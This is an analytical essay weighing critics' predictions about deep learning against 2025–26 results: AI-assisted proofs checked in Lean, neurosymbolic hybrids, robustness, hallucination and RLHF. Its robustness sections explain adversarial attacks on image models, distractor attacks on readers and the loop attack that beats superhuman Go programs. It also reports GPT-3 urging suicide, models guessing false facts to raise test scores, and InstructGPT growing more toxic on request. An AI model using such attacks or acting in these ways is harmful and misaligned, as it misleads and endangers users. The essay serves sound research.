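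In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language without a proof checker. The problems differed from those of 2024, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. But the 2025 results, which came out before Belle and Marcus's paper, are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that logical reasoning makes a separate solver, outside the LLM, "unavoidable".

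The critics could answer that symbolic software may have helped to train these models, and the companies did not disclose enough to rule this out. But that would be a different claim, because a model trained with the help of such software could still solve problems without it.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved. Outside mathematicians checked the written argument, and within a week another company's system had translated it into the proof checker Lean, assuming one deep theorem of number theory. Lean confirmed a proof that already existed, so that check cannot explain how the model found it.

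Lean played a bigger part in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI put its results entirely into Lean. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt. For those results, at least, the model did not need an expert to guide it at every stage. As of 12 November, though, nobody had run the strictest Lean tests on many of them.

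Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof also covers a more general version for a family of related functions.

Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, he wrote that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and had guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One step needed a substitute for a tool that works for functions but not for whole numbers. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested chaining together √X copies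 of a construction called a theta lift, which Alpöge expected to astonish mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

He published the proof only in Lean, as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. Computer-checked proofs can still go wrong in a few ways, and Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

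1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated, without quietly changing a definition?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference?

The last question mattered because in September the security company Trail of Bits had found a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Independently written kernels are a safeguard because they are unlikely to share the same mistake.

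The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that the new theorem matched it. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks the same day and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

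The network and Alpöge found the argument, and Lean, which is symbolic software, established that it was correct. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it does not work out how to prove a theorem like this one. This almost reverses the division of labour that Marcus proposed in 2018, since the network did much of the abstract reasoning. But he was right that a fallible network benefits from being combined with symbolic software. Without Lean, mathematicians might have needed years to decide whether to believe the proof.

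### Marcus's reading of the Riemann proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and argued that people had misread it. In his view, a brilliant mathematician had driven the process, and current AI could not have done it alone. The result had also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people wrote over many years. Biology, business and robotics have no such library and no easy way to verify an answer, so he doubted the method would carry over to them. He compared the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

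He also described the proof as 250,000 pages long, "hardly elegant". That figure came from Alpöge's announcement, but the next day Alpöge withdrew it as a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Marcus could not have known this, and his main argument doesn't need the number. (Whether people can understand the proof is a separate problem.)

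His point about human guidance is fair, but his claim that AI could not have managed alone is a guess until someone tries the same problem without an expert. The October results make that guess less safe than it would have been in the spring. He also called Lean a "symbolic AI solving system", which credits it with work that Claude and Alpöge did.

The Deep Blue comparison seems weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming. It remains uncertain whether training that makes a model better at proofs also makes it better at work without clear answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the proof. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

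Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that the boundary lies where answers stop being testable. They disagree about how much of the world has testable answers and how much that matters. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other subjects, and so far they have.

### Hybrids against learned systems

The fairest test of the remedy claim is to compare a system with hand-built structure to a learned one on the same task. Since 2018, hybrids have beaten learned systems in several such comparisons, mostly in narrow settings. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, told Scientific American about one such hybrid, in which a network recognises the objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports another, by Timothy Duggan and colleagues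 at Tufts University, in which robots solved the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a network picks out the relevant facts in a simulated home and a search program plans the chores. *NS-VLA* (2026) splits a robot's instructions into named steps before a network carries them out.

| Task | With hand-built structure | Learned alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about objects in pictures | 99% correct with about 70,000 training examples, 92% with about 7,000 | 99% with 700,000 |
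| Robot Tower of Hanoi, three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| The same with four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | Both models failed |
| Household chores in two simulators | 94.5–99.5% and 90.3–97.8% | Substantially lower |
| Long robot tasks (the LIBERO-Long benchmark), after the first step | 57.9% | 25.0% and 40.9% |

The Tufts hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy than the learned models. In the household tests, a small network with a symbolic planner was more reliable than a much larger network without one. These large advantages appear where the critics expected them, in long sequences of steps and in problems bigger than those in training.

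But some of the advantages may not last. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) trained a robot network by trial and error, without a symbolic planner, and raised its success on LIBERO-Long from 17.3% to 97.6%. Its set-up differed from that of *NS-VLA*, so the result does not prove that the learned system is better, but it suggests that earlier learned systems were far from their limit. General LLMs likewise overtook hand-built solvers on ARC.

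AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't clearly support either side. Belle and Marcus count it as neurosymbolic in spirit because DeepMind built geometric constraints into it. Those constraints helped when the method was new, but removing several of them helped make the third version, released in 2024, more accurate on many tasks. That version sometimes produced molecules with the wrong handedness, an error the old constraints had prevented.

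Hand-built structure also has drawbacks. Someone has to write the rules, and the Tufts planner works only because people had described the puzzle to it. The Cyc project has been writing down common sense since 1984 and has more than 25 million axioms, but the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", since everyday rules have so many exceptions. These systems can also need a lot of computation. One that reasons exactly about uncertain facts may have to consider every combination of them, about a million for 20 yes-or-no facts and a trillion for 40. Marra and colleagues describe approximations that reduce this problem but don't remove it.

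They also describe a problem that matters more for alignment, called a reasoning shortcut. Suppose designers give a self-driving car the rule that it must stop for red lights and pedestrians. The network that identifies objects for this rule could learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the car would still stop correctly every time. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. The rule was correct and the system followed it, but the designers did not know that the symbol "red light" also covered pedestrians.

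d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes such systems as a cure for unreliable AI and as a better route to alignment than reinforcement learning. An explicit rule can indeed block a forbidden action in a way that a mere penalty in training cannot. But it can only guarantee good behaviour if the network recognises the situations that the rule is about, and somebody still has to teach it those. Belle and Marcus accept that networks can learn properties other than the intended ones, and they call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient.

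No general-purpose hybrid beats the leading LLMs, but this is only weak evidence against hybrids, because companies have spent much more on LLMs. Marra and colleagues think academic researchers would usually struggle to compete with industry's data and computing power. Still, Marcus has recommended hybrids for decades, and the ones that reached the frontier are mostly general networks that learned to use symbolic tools.

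| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining networks with symbols makes them more capable and dependable (Marcus, 2018) | Remedy | Held in a weaker form | True of proof checking and several narrow tasks, but less structured systems have overtaken some hybrids |
| Symbols should do the inference and abstraction (Marcus, 2018), read as a requirement | Remedy | Failed | In the mathematics of 2026, networks did much of both |
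| A separate logical solver is "unavoidable" (Belle and Marcus, 2026), applied to olympiad mathematics | Limit | Failed | Two models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 without one |
| Neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress (Belle and Marcus, 2026) | Limit, hedged | Untestable as worded | If any code interpreter counts, almost every leading system is neurosymbolic |
| Adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake" (Sutton, 2025) | Remedy, denied | Held in a weaker form | General learners often catch up, but hybrids still win some tasks with less data and energy |
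| Verifiable methods will help mathematics more than other subjects (Marcus, 2024, by his own account) | Reliability | Held | Open-ended work has improved much less |
| The methods behind the Riemann proof will not generalise widely (Marcus, 2026) | Limit, hedged | Open | Two weeks is too short a time to tell |

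## Did the predicted fragility persist?

The critics also predicted uneven performance within a single task. In his 2018 appraisal, Marcus wrote that deep learning handles most of a subject well but is "easily fooled", and that networks "start to break down on cases further out in the periphery". He attributed this to the same inability to extrapolate that he had found in his 1997 copying networks.

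A high average score cannot refute this prediction, because unusual cases barely affect an average. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unusual, and a system fails in all of those but no others. It scores 99.9%, but over 1,000 independent situations it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of failing at least once. A system would count against the prediction only if it did about as well on unusual cases as on ordinary ones.

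People use "fragility" for at least three problems. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a self-driving car trained in Arizona encounters snow. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no source, and it can occur in response to an ordinary question. Progress on one problem need not bring progress on the others.

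### Distracting text

Marcus's main evidence from language was a test in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). They gave models a paragraph and a question about it, then added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one case, a model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

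Across sixteen models, the mean F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This was a mild form of deliberate attack, since the program tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. When one sentence was picked at random, the models' mean was about 47%, while people's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

Later models have done better on similar tests, though nobody seems to have repeated the original test on the latest systems. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions that require combining several facts. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 tests of reading, reasoning, tool use and alignment.

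| Date of study | System | Added text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sixteen reading models, mean | The worst of up to five look-alike sentences | 75.4 | 36.4 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Four fake paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An unrelated document | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Look-alike text | 77.8 | 48.0 |

The last drop is exaggerated because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. Gemini lost only 4.5 points on competition mathematics but about 50 on each of two tests that involve reading several documents. On one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than five points, so the large drop is not inherent to transformers. Gemini also fell from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, so distracting text can affect both accuracy and behaviour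 that matters for alignment.

Meaningless text does much less harm on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four tests, partly because some answers became right while others became wrong. But on the 10% of questions where the added text did the most harm, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the test, and Mistral Large 3's fell by as much as 53. These questions differed between models, so testers cannot use one list of vulnerable questions for every model.

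It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that it partly reduced the instability, while Lee and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as models reasoned for longer about text containing distractors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar problem with images. With irrelevant objects added, one ordinary model kept 92.1% of its accuracy, while versions of it trained to reason kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. The findings may differ because made-up words offer nothing to reason about, whereas a plausible distractor can mislead a long chain of reasoning.

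### Unfamiliar images

ImageNet, the benchmark on which deep learning broke through in 2012, consists mostly of ordinary photographs from the web. Researchers later collected harder pictures of similar objects to test how well networks handle distribution shift. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used these pictures to compare a standard network trained on ImageNet with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and their captions.

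| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Household objects in odd positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs selected because they fooled an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The two networks performed equally well on average but very differently on unusual cases, which supports Marcus's warning about averages. However, CLIP, which did better on the unusual cases, had no symbolic model of objects. Later experiments traced its advantage mainly to the variety of its training images, so networks did not need added structure to recognise a banana in a sketch.

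Despite these results, CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier, apparently because its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP had done little to solve brittle generalisation and had mostly avoided it by training on data varied enough that most test images resembled something in it. Marcus had described this strategy in 2018, writing that researchers could broaden the training examples but that this worked better for images than for language. He identified the strategy correctly but underestimated how well it would work, especially for language.

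### Driverless cars

Driverless cars became a standard example for the critics because unusual situations keep arising on the road. In 2018 Marcus warned that AI could face a sharp downturn if the cars proved unsafe at scale or never achieved full autonomy, though he did not predict that they would fail.

Waymo's cars now give over half a million rides a week. Waymo compared their crash record over more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with that of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It found 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. It also found 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three instead of 58.

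An independent study found a smaller advantage. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, has pointed out that the software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not apply to today's cars.

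Waymo has done worse on freeways. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes a recall of 3,871 cars that might enter construction zones at speed. According to the recall notice, the system may have failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and, after making changes, gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything.

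The city record does not offset the freeway record, because an earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets. The trouble also extends beyond freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over flooded roads and stopped school buses. These are the kind of unusual cases the critics had in mind. The construction-zone problem also returned after Waymo tried to fix it.

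But anyone who expected such cases to make driverless cars more dangerous than human drivers was wrong about city streets. The crash figures already include whatever odd situations the cars met there, and people also make mistakes in familiar situations, for example when tired or drunk. However, the cars are not a clean test of learning alone. As Quartz (2026) notes, they drove only on urban roads that had been mapped in advance, so the designers had supplied some of the knowledge.

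### Attacks on images

An attacker can make a network misclassify an image with changes too small for a person to notice. The simplest case is a classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. If the attacker changes every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score then falls by about 5.9, which could easily reverse a confident answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015. Deep networks are more complicated, but an attacker can use backpropagation to find which way to change each pixel. This is why a system that copes well with random noise may still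 have no defence against an attacker.

Attacks on images work because networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang's distractors worked for nearly the opposite reason, because the reading models were not sensitive enough to changes in meaning, such as "Champ Bowl" for "Super Bowl".

Marcus collected examples such as a 3D-printed turtle that one network classified as a rifle and a parking sign with stickers that another labelled a well-stocked refrigerator. He wrote that despite four years of research, "no robust solution has been found". Defences have improved since then, mainly because developers train networks on images altered to fool them. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under a standard attack on small images, compared with 94% without the attack. People classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly, so part of the gap came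 from images that the attack had made ambiguous even to people. Attackers can still defeat the safeguards on deployed LLMs.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker that lost to human amateurs but won over 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at superhuman settings. A robust system should be easy to build in Go, because the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs train by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

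The adversarial program won by leading KataGo to form a loop of stones, then surrounding and capturing the loop. KataGo apparently did not detect the threat until it could no longer save the stones. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo searches through a tree of possible continuations before each move, but this does not reliably correct the network's mistake. The network guides which continuations the search examines and evaluates the positions they lead to, so if it is confidently wrong about a loop, the search can miss the right reply. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games, includes positions in which a billion search steps did not find the correct move.

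In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | How often new attackers won |
|---|---|
| Practise on positions taken from the attack | 91% for one attacker with 512 search steps per move; 56% for another, against a later version with 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% for one attacker with 512 steps, but 4% with 4,096; 42% for another with 65,536 steps |
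| Replace the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% with 65,536 steps |

The repairs worked well against the attacks they were designed for. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier attackers when it used a small amount of search. But it did not learn the general lesson about loops, which a novice can learn from one explanation, and new attackers beat it with small variations in the shape. One of them needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the repaired program.

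The transformer failed too, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about a weakness that all the copies share. They did not rule out a problem with deep learning in general.

These results support the prediction that networks will fail on odd cases despite an excellent average, but they are also awkward for the critics who made it. In 2018 Marcus had described programs of this type as "a deeply structured hybrid", close to what he had been advocating, because they combined networks with tree search. KataGo has even more built-in structure, including an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule against repeating a position, yet one of the new attackers won by exploiting that rule.

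Wang and colleagues had also tried a hand-written defence. Their first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. They added a rule that prevented such passes, which stopped this attack completely. They then trained the loop attacker against the protected program, and the rule gave no protection against it.

### Invented facts

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that the networks of the day could not keep facts about an individual separate from facts about similar individuals. If such a network learned that his Aunt Esther had won the lottery, it would tend to predict that people like her had won too. A network stores everything in the same weights, so adjusting them for one person changes its answers about others. This is a good early description of one kind of hallucination, though chatbots later produced a wider range,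 including fictitious court cases and references.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions. Zhang and colleagues included a set of short factual questions that models had to answer from memory, with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered 50.0% correctly, and the other seven models between 11.1% and 41.8%. The remaining responses could include refusals as well as invented answers, so their share is only an upper limit on the hallucination rate.

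*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), the best-known explanation of hallucination, argues that some errors follow from the statistics of learning. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

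That does not explain why a model guesses when it could admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blamed the way tests are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

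Figures that OpenAI published with the paper suggest that this matters a great deal. On a set of factual questions, its older o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A smaller version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time but wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer the rest. This reduction in errors did not require an added database or logic.

Marcus's explanation and this one are compatible. Shared weights could explain why a model mixes up similar people, and scoring could explain why it states the result confidently. Kalai and colleagues also conceded that a database combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Explicit symbols have a real advantage here, because a system with separate records can detect when one is missing, but the database and calculator could not answer most of what people ask.

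### Would symbols have made the systems sturdier?

Built-in structure did not protect the reading models of 2017 from distracting sentences. Two of the sixteen models Jia and Liang tested used trees that recorded the grammatical relations between words. Their scores fell from 80.1% and 76.9% to 35.0% and 33.9%, slightly below the average for all sixteen. Grammar may have been the wrong kind of structure, since the distracting sentences were also grammatical.

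Tools can even make models more fragile. Lee and colleagues gave models a workflow that included search tools and calculators. The workflow improved performance on clean inputs, but when the inputs contained distractors, the models did worse than they had without the tools. They relied on misleading results and carried early mistakes into later steps. If any network with tools counts as neurosymbolic, some neurosymbolic systems are more fragile than plain networks.

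Some repairs reduced the fragility without adding symbols. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that became less likely to complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" when an irrelevant sentence about computers came first. It traced part of the problem to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, were blocked from using the irrelevant text, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. Lee and colleagues instead rewarded a small model for picking out the helpful information, which raised its average score from 35.7 to 55.5 with unrelated documents and from 24.6 to 33.4 with look-alike text. Neither repair removed the fragility completely, but both suggest that at least part of it comes from what networks have learned to do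 with their input, not from a lack of built-in rules.

The strongest argument for hybrids is that they can fail more safely. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs wrote logical rules for answering questions about scenes. The rules from three of four leading models were perfect on simple artificial scenes. GPT-5's rules scored only 41.8% on a more varied set of questions, but in most failures they gave no answer instead of a wrong one. A supervisor can pass an unanswered question to a person but may not notice a confident wrong answer.

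Hand-written systems also fail in situations their programmers did not anticipate, as Marcus acknowledged when he called symbolic AI brittle. Any system built from limited experience or limited rules will have gaps. Networks are distinctive because they usually give a fluent or confident answer in those gaps, and because fixing one gap often leaves a similar one nearby.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
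|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning does well on most cases but is "easily fooled" (Marcus, 2018) | Reliability | Held | It described the systems of the time, and later ones still make errors that a good average hides |
| Networks break down far from their training data (Marcus, 2018), read as a forecast | Reliability | Held in a weaker form | Broader data made many unusual cases familiar, but look-alike text and construction zones still cause failures |
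| Networks need added structure to recognise objects in unfamiliar forms (a common reading) | Limit | Failed | CLIP did so after training on more varied images |
| Unusual cases will make driverless cars more dangerous than people (a common reading) | Reliability | Held in a weaker form | Waymo has far fewer injury crashes on city streets, but California barred it from freeways |
| There is "no robust solution" to deliberate attacks (Marcus, 2018) | Reliability | Held | New attackers beat every repaired Go program, and defended image networks still lose accuracy |
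| Networks will attribute facts to the wrong individuals (Marcus, 2001) | Reliability | Held | LLMs still state false facts, though models that decline to answer do so less |
| They do so because they lack separate records for individuals (Marcus, 2001) | Limit | Open | Rare facts and tests that reward guessing explain much of the problem too |
| Hybrid systems will be sturdier (the critics' general proposal) | Remedy | Held in a weaker form | Logical rules can withhold an answer, but parse trees, tree search and tools did not prevent failures |

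## Can human values be learned from text and feedback?

The critics expected machines to misunderstand people as well as physical situations, such as a driverless car failing to recognize that a freeway lane is closed. They thought people would be harder to understand because harm and fairness are more abstract than lanes and look different in every case. These predictions about people bear on alignment more directly than the ones about grammar or puzzles.

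### What the critics said about harm and justice

In 2018, Marcus wrote that the representations deep networks had learned thus far did not "naturally apply to abstract concepts like" justice, democracy or meddling. According to a review by McLaughlin (2019), Marcus and Davis held in *Rebooting AI* that machines with concepts of time, space and causality could also follow general instructions, such as that a robot may not injure a human being. Marcus said in an interview (Violante, *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*) that machines "need to understand what 'harm' is" to weigh the risks of their actions, and that "current systems literally have no way to do this". In The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, he said society would eventually have to "mandate some set of innate values", because a household robot must recognise the value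 of human life before it leaves the factory. He did not want this to depend on what the training data happened to contain.

Marcus gave his boldest version in November 2021, in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. Language models then often produced abusive text. He said this problem "is never going to be solved", because transformers were the wrong architecture for it and nobody could give them an instruction as simple as "Don't say anything mean-spirited". He described a trial of GPT-3 as a suicide-prevention counsellor, in which the model told someone that they should kill themselves. Ordinary software could include a check that rules out such replies, but for GPT-3, he said, "There is no way to build it."

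*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, by Chomsky and colleagues, defined moral thinking as limiting one's creativity with principles about what ought to be, while being able to criticise those principles. Co-author Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. It listed arguments on both sides and said it had no personal perspective. The essay concluded that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint", and either endorse ethical and unethical decisions alike or commit to nothing. Fortune (2023) reported that this limitation "may be" insurmountable, but the essay's phrase is "ineradicable defects".

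The Mars conversation is poor evidence for that. By the essay's own account, ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects, so its evasions may reflect OpenAI's policy rather than an inability. And when Sebastian Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. These answers contradict the charge that it never took a stand, but support the charge that it would endorse either side.

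### An innate moral grammar

Nativists have a theory of why moral concepts might have to be inborn, which the legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser modelled on Chomsky's account of language. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* explains that, on this theory, children have a universal moral grammar, which lets them analyse an action and its context and so quickly acquire the morality of their own culture. *Early ethics* lists three of the grammar's proposed principles: harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act, harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it, and harm as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect.

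In 2007 Hauser, Mikhail and others reported how several thousand people had judged runaway-trolley stories on the internet. About 85% thought it permissible to divert a trolley away from five people and towards one, but only 12% thought it permissible to push a man into its path. Another pair of stories tested whether it matters if a death is a means or a side effect. In both, someone diverts the trolley onto a loop of track, where it kills one man. Of those asked, 56% approved when the man's body stopped the trolley, and 72% approved when a heavy object behind him stopped it, so that his death was only a side effect. Most people could not give an adequate reason for judging the first two stories differently.

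Nativists argue that children must start with moral principles, or at least with a strong tendency to find them. Children as young as three or four already take intentions into account and treat hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas to school. Nativists say adults can't have taught them the principles behind these judgments, because adults can't state those principles themselves. They add that children can't have learned the principles from examples alone, because the examples they see fit many other rules just as well.

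This is a "poverty of the stimulus" argument, so it depends on how much evidence children actually get. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* accepts the form of the inference, but points out that an influential account of how people learn norms does not address whether children could acquire them through ordinary learning by the age of three to five.

Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave a learning-based answer in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only spilling paint, which covers four kinds of incident, or also forbids leaving spilt paint on the floor, which brings the total to twelve. If adults' corrections are a random sample of violations, each kind of spilling incident has a 1/4 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1/12 chance under the broad one. Three corrections that all concern spilling therefore raise the odds in favour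 of the narrow rule by a factor of (1/4)³ ÷ (1/12)³ = 27. The child can infer without being told that the rule is about acting and not about allowing, because the absence of other examples is evidence for the narrow rule.

To test this, they showed adults several violations of an unfamiliar rule and asked whether it also covered someone who merely let the forbidden situation continue. Adults who saw only examples of people causing the situation tended to read the rule narrowly, while those who also saw examples of people allowing it read the rule broadly. The experiment shows that people can learn a principle like the first one from a few examples. But the participants already had the concepts of acting, allowing and intending, and the calculation works only for a learner who has both rules in mind. Nativists can reply that these concepts are themselves innate.

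This dispute, like the one about grammar, matters less for AI because an LLM has far more evidence than a child. Its training text contains court judgments, advice columns, novels and centuries of moral philosophy, including many explicit statements of principles that Hauser's participants could not put into words.

### How developers train a value in

Developers put values into a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of information about what people approve of but doesn't train it to act that way. If a conversation turns abusive, for example, the most likely continuation is more abuse. Marcus described this problem in 2021.

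The next stage is imitation. People write good answers to sample requests, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. This works quickly, but nobody can write an example for every situation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only comparisons:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people pick the ones they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. It usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point then means that people choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%.
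3. The first model practises on new requests and adjusts its weights to maximise r − β × D, where D measures how far it has drifted from its starting point and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, it might find strange text that the reward model overrates.

In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a model trained this way. A few months earlier, Marcus had said that no one could give such systems an instruction. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it produced about as many, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF had taught the model to follow instructions about toxicity, including harmful ones.

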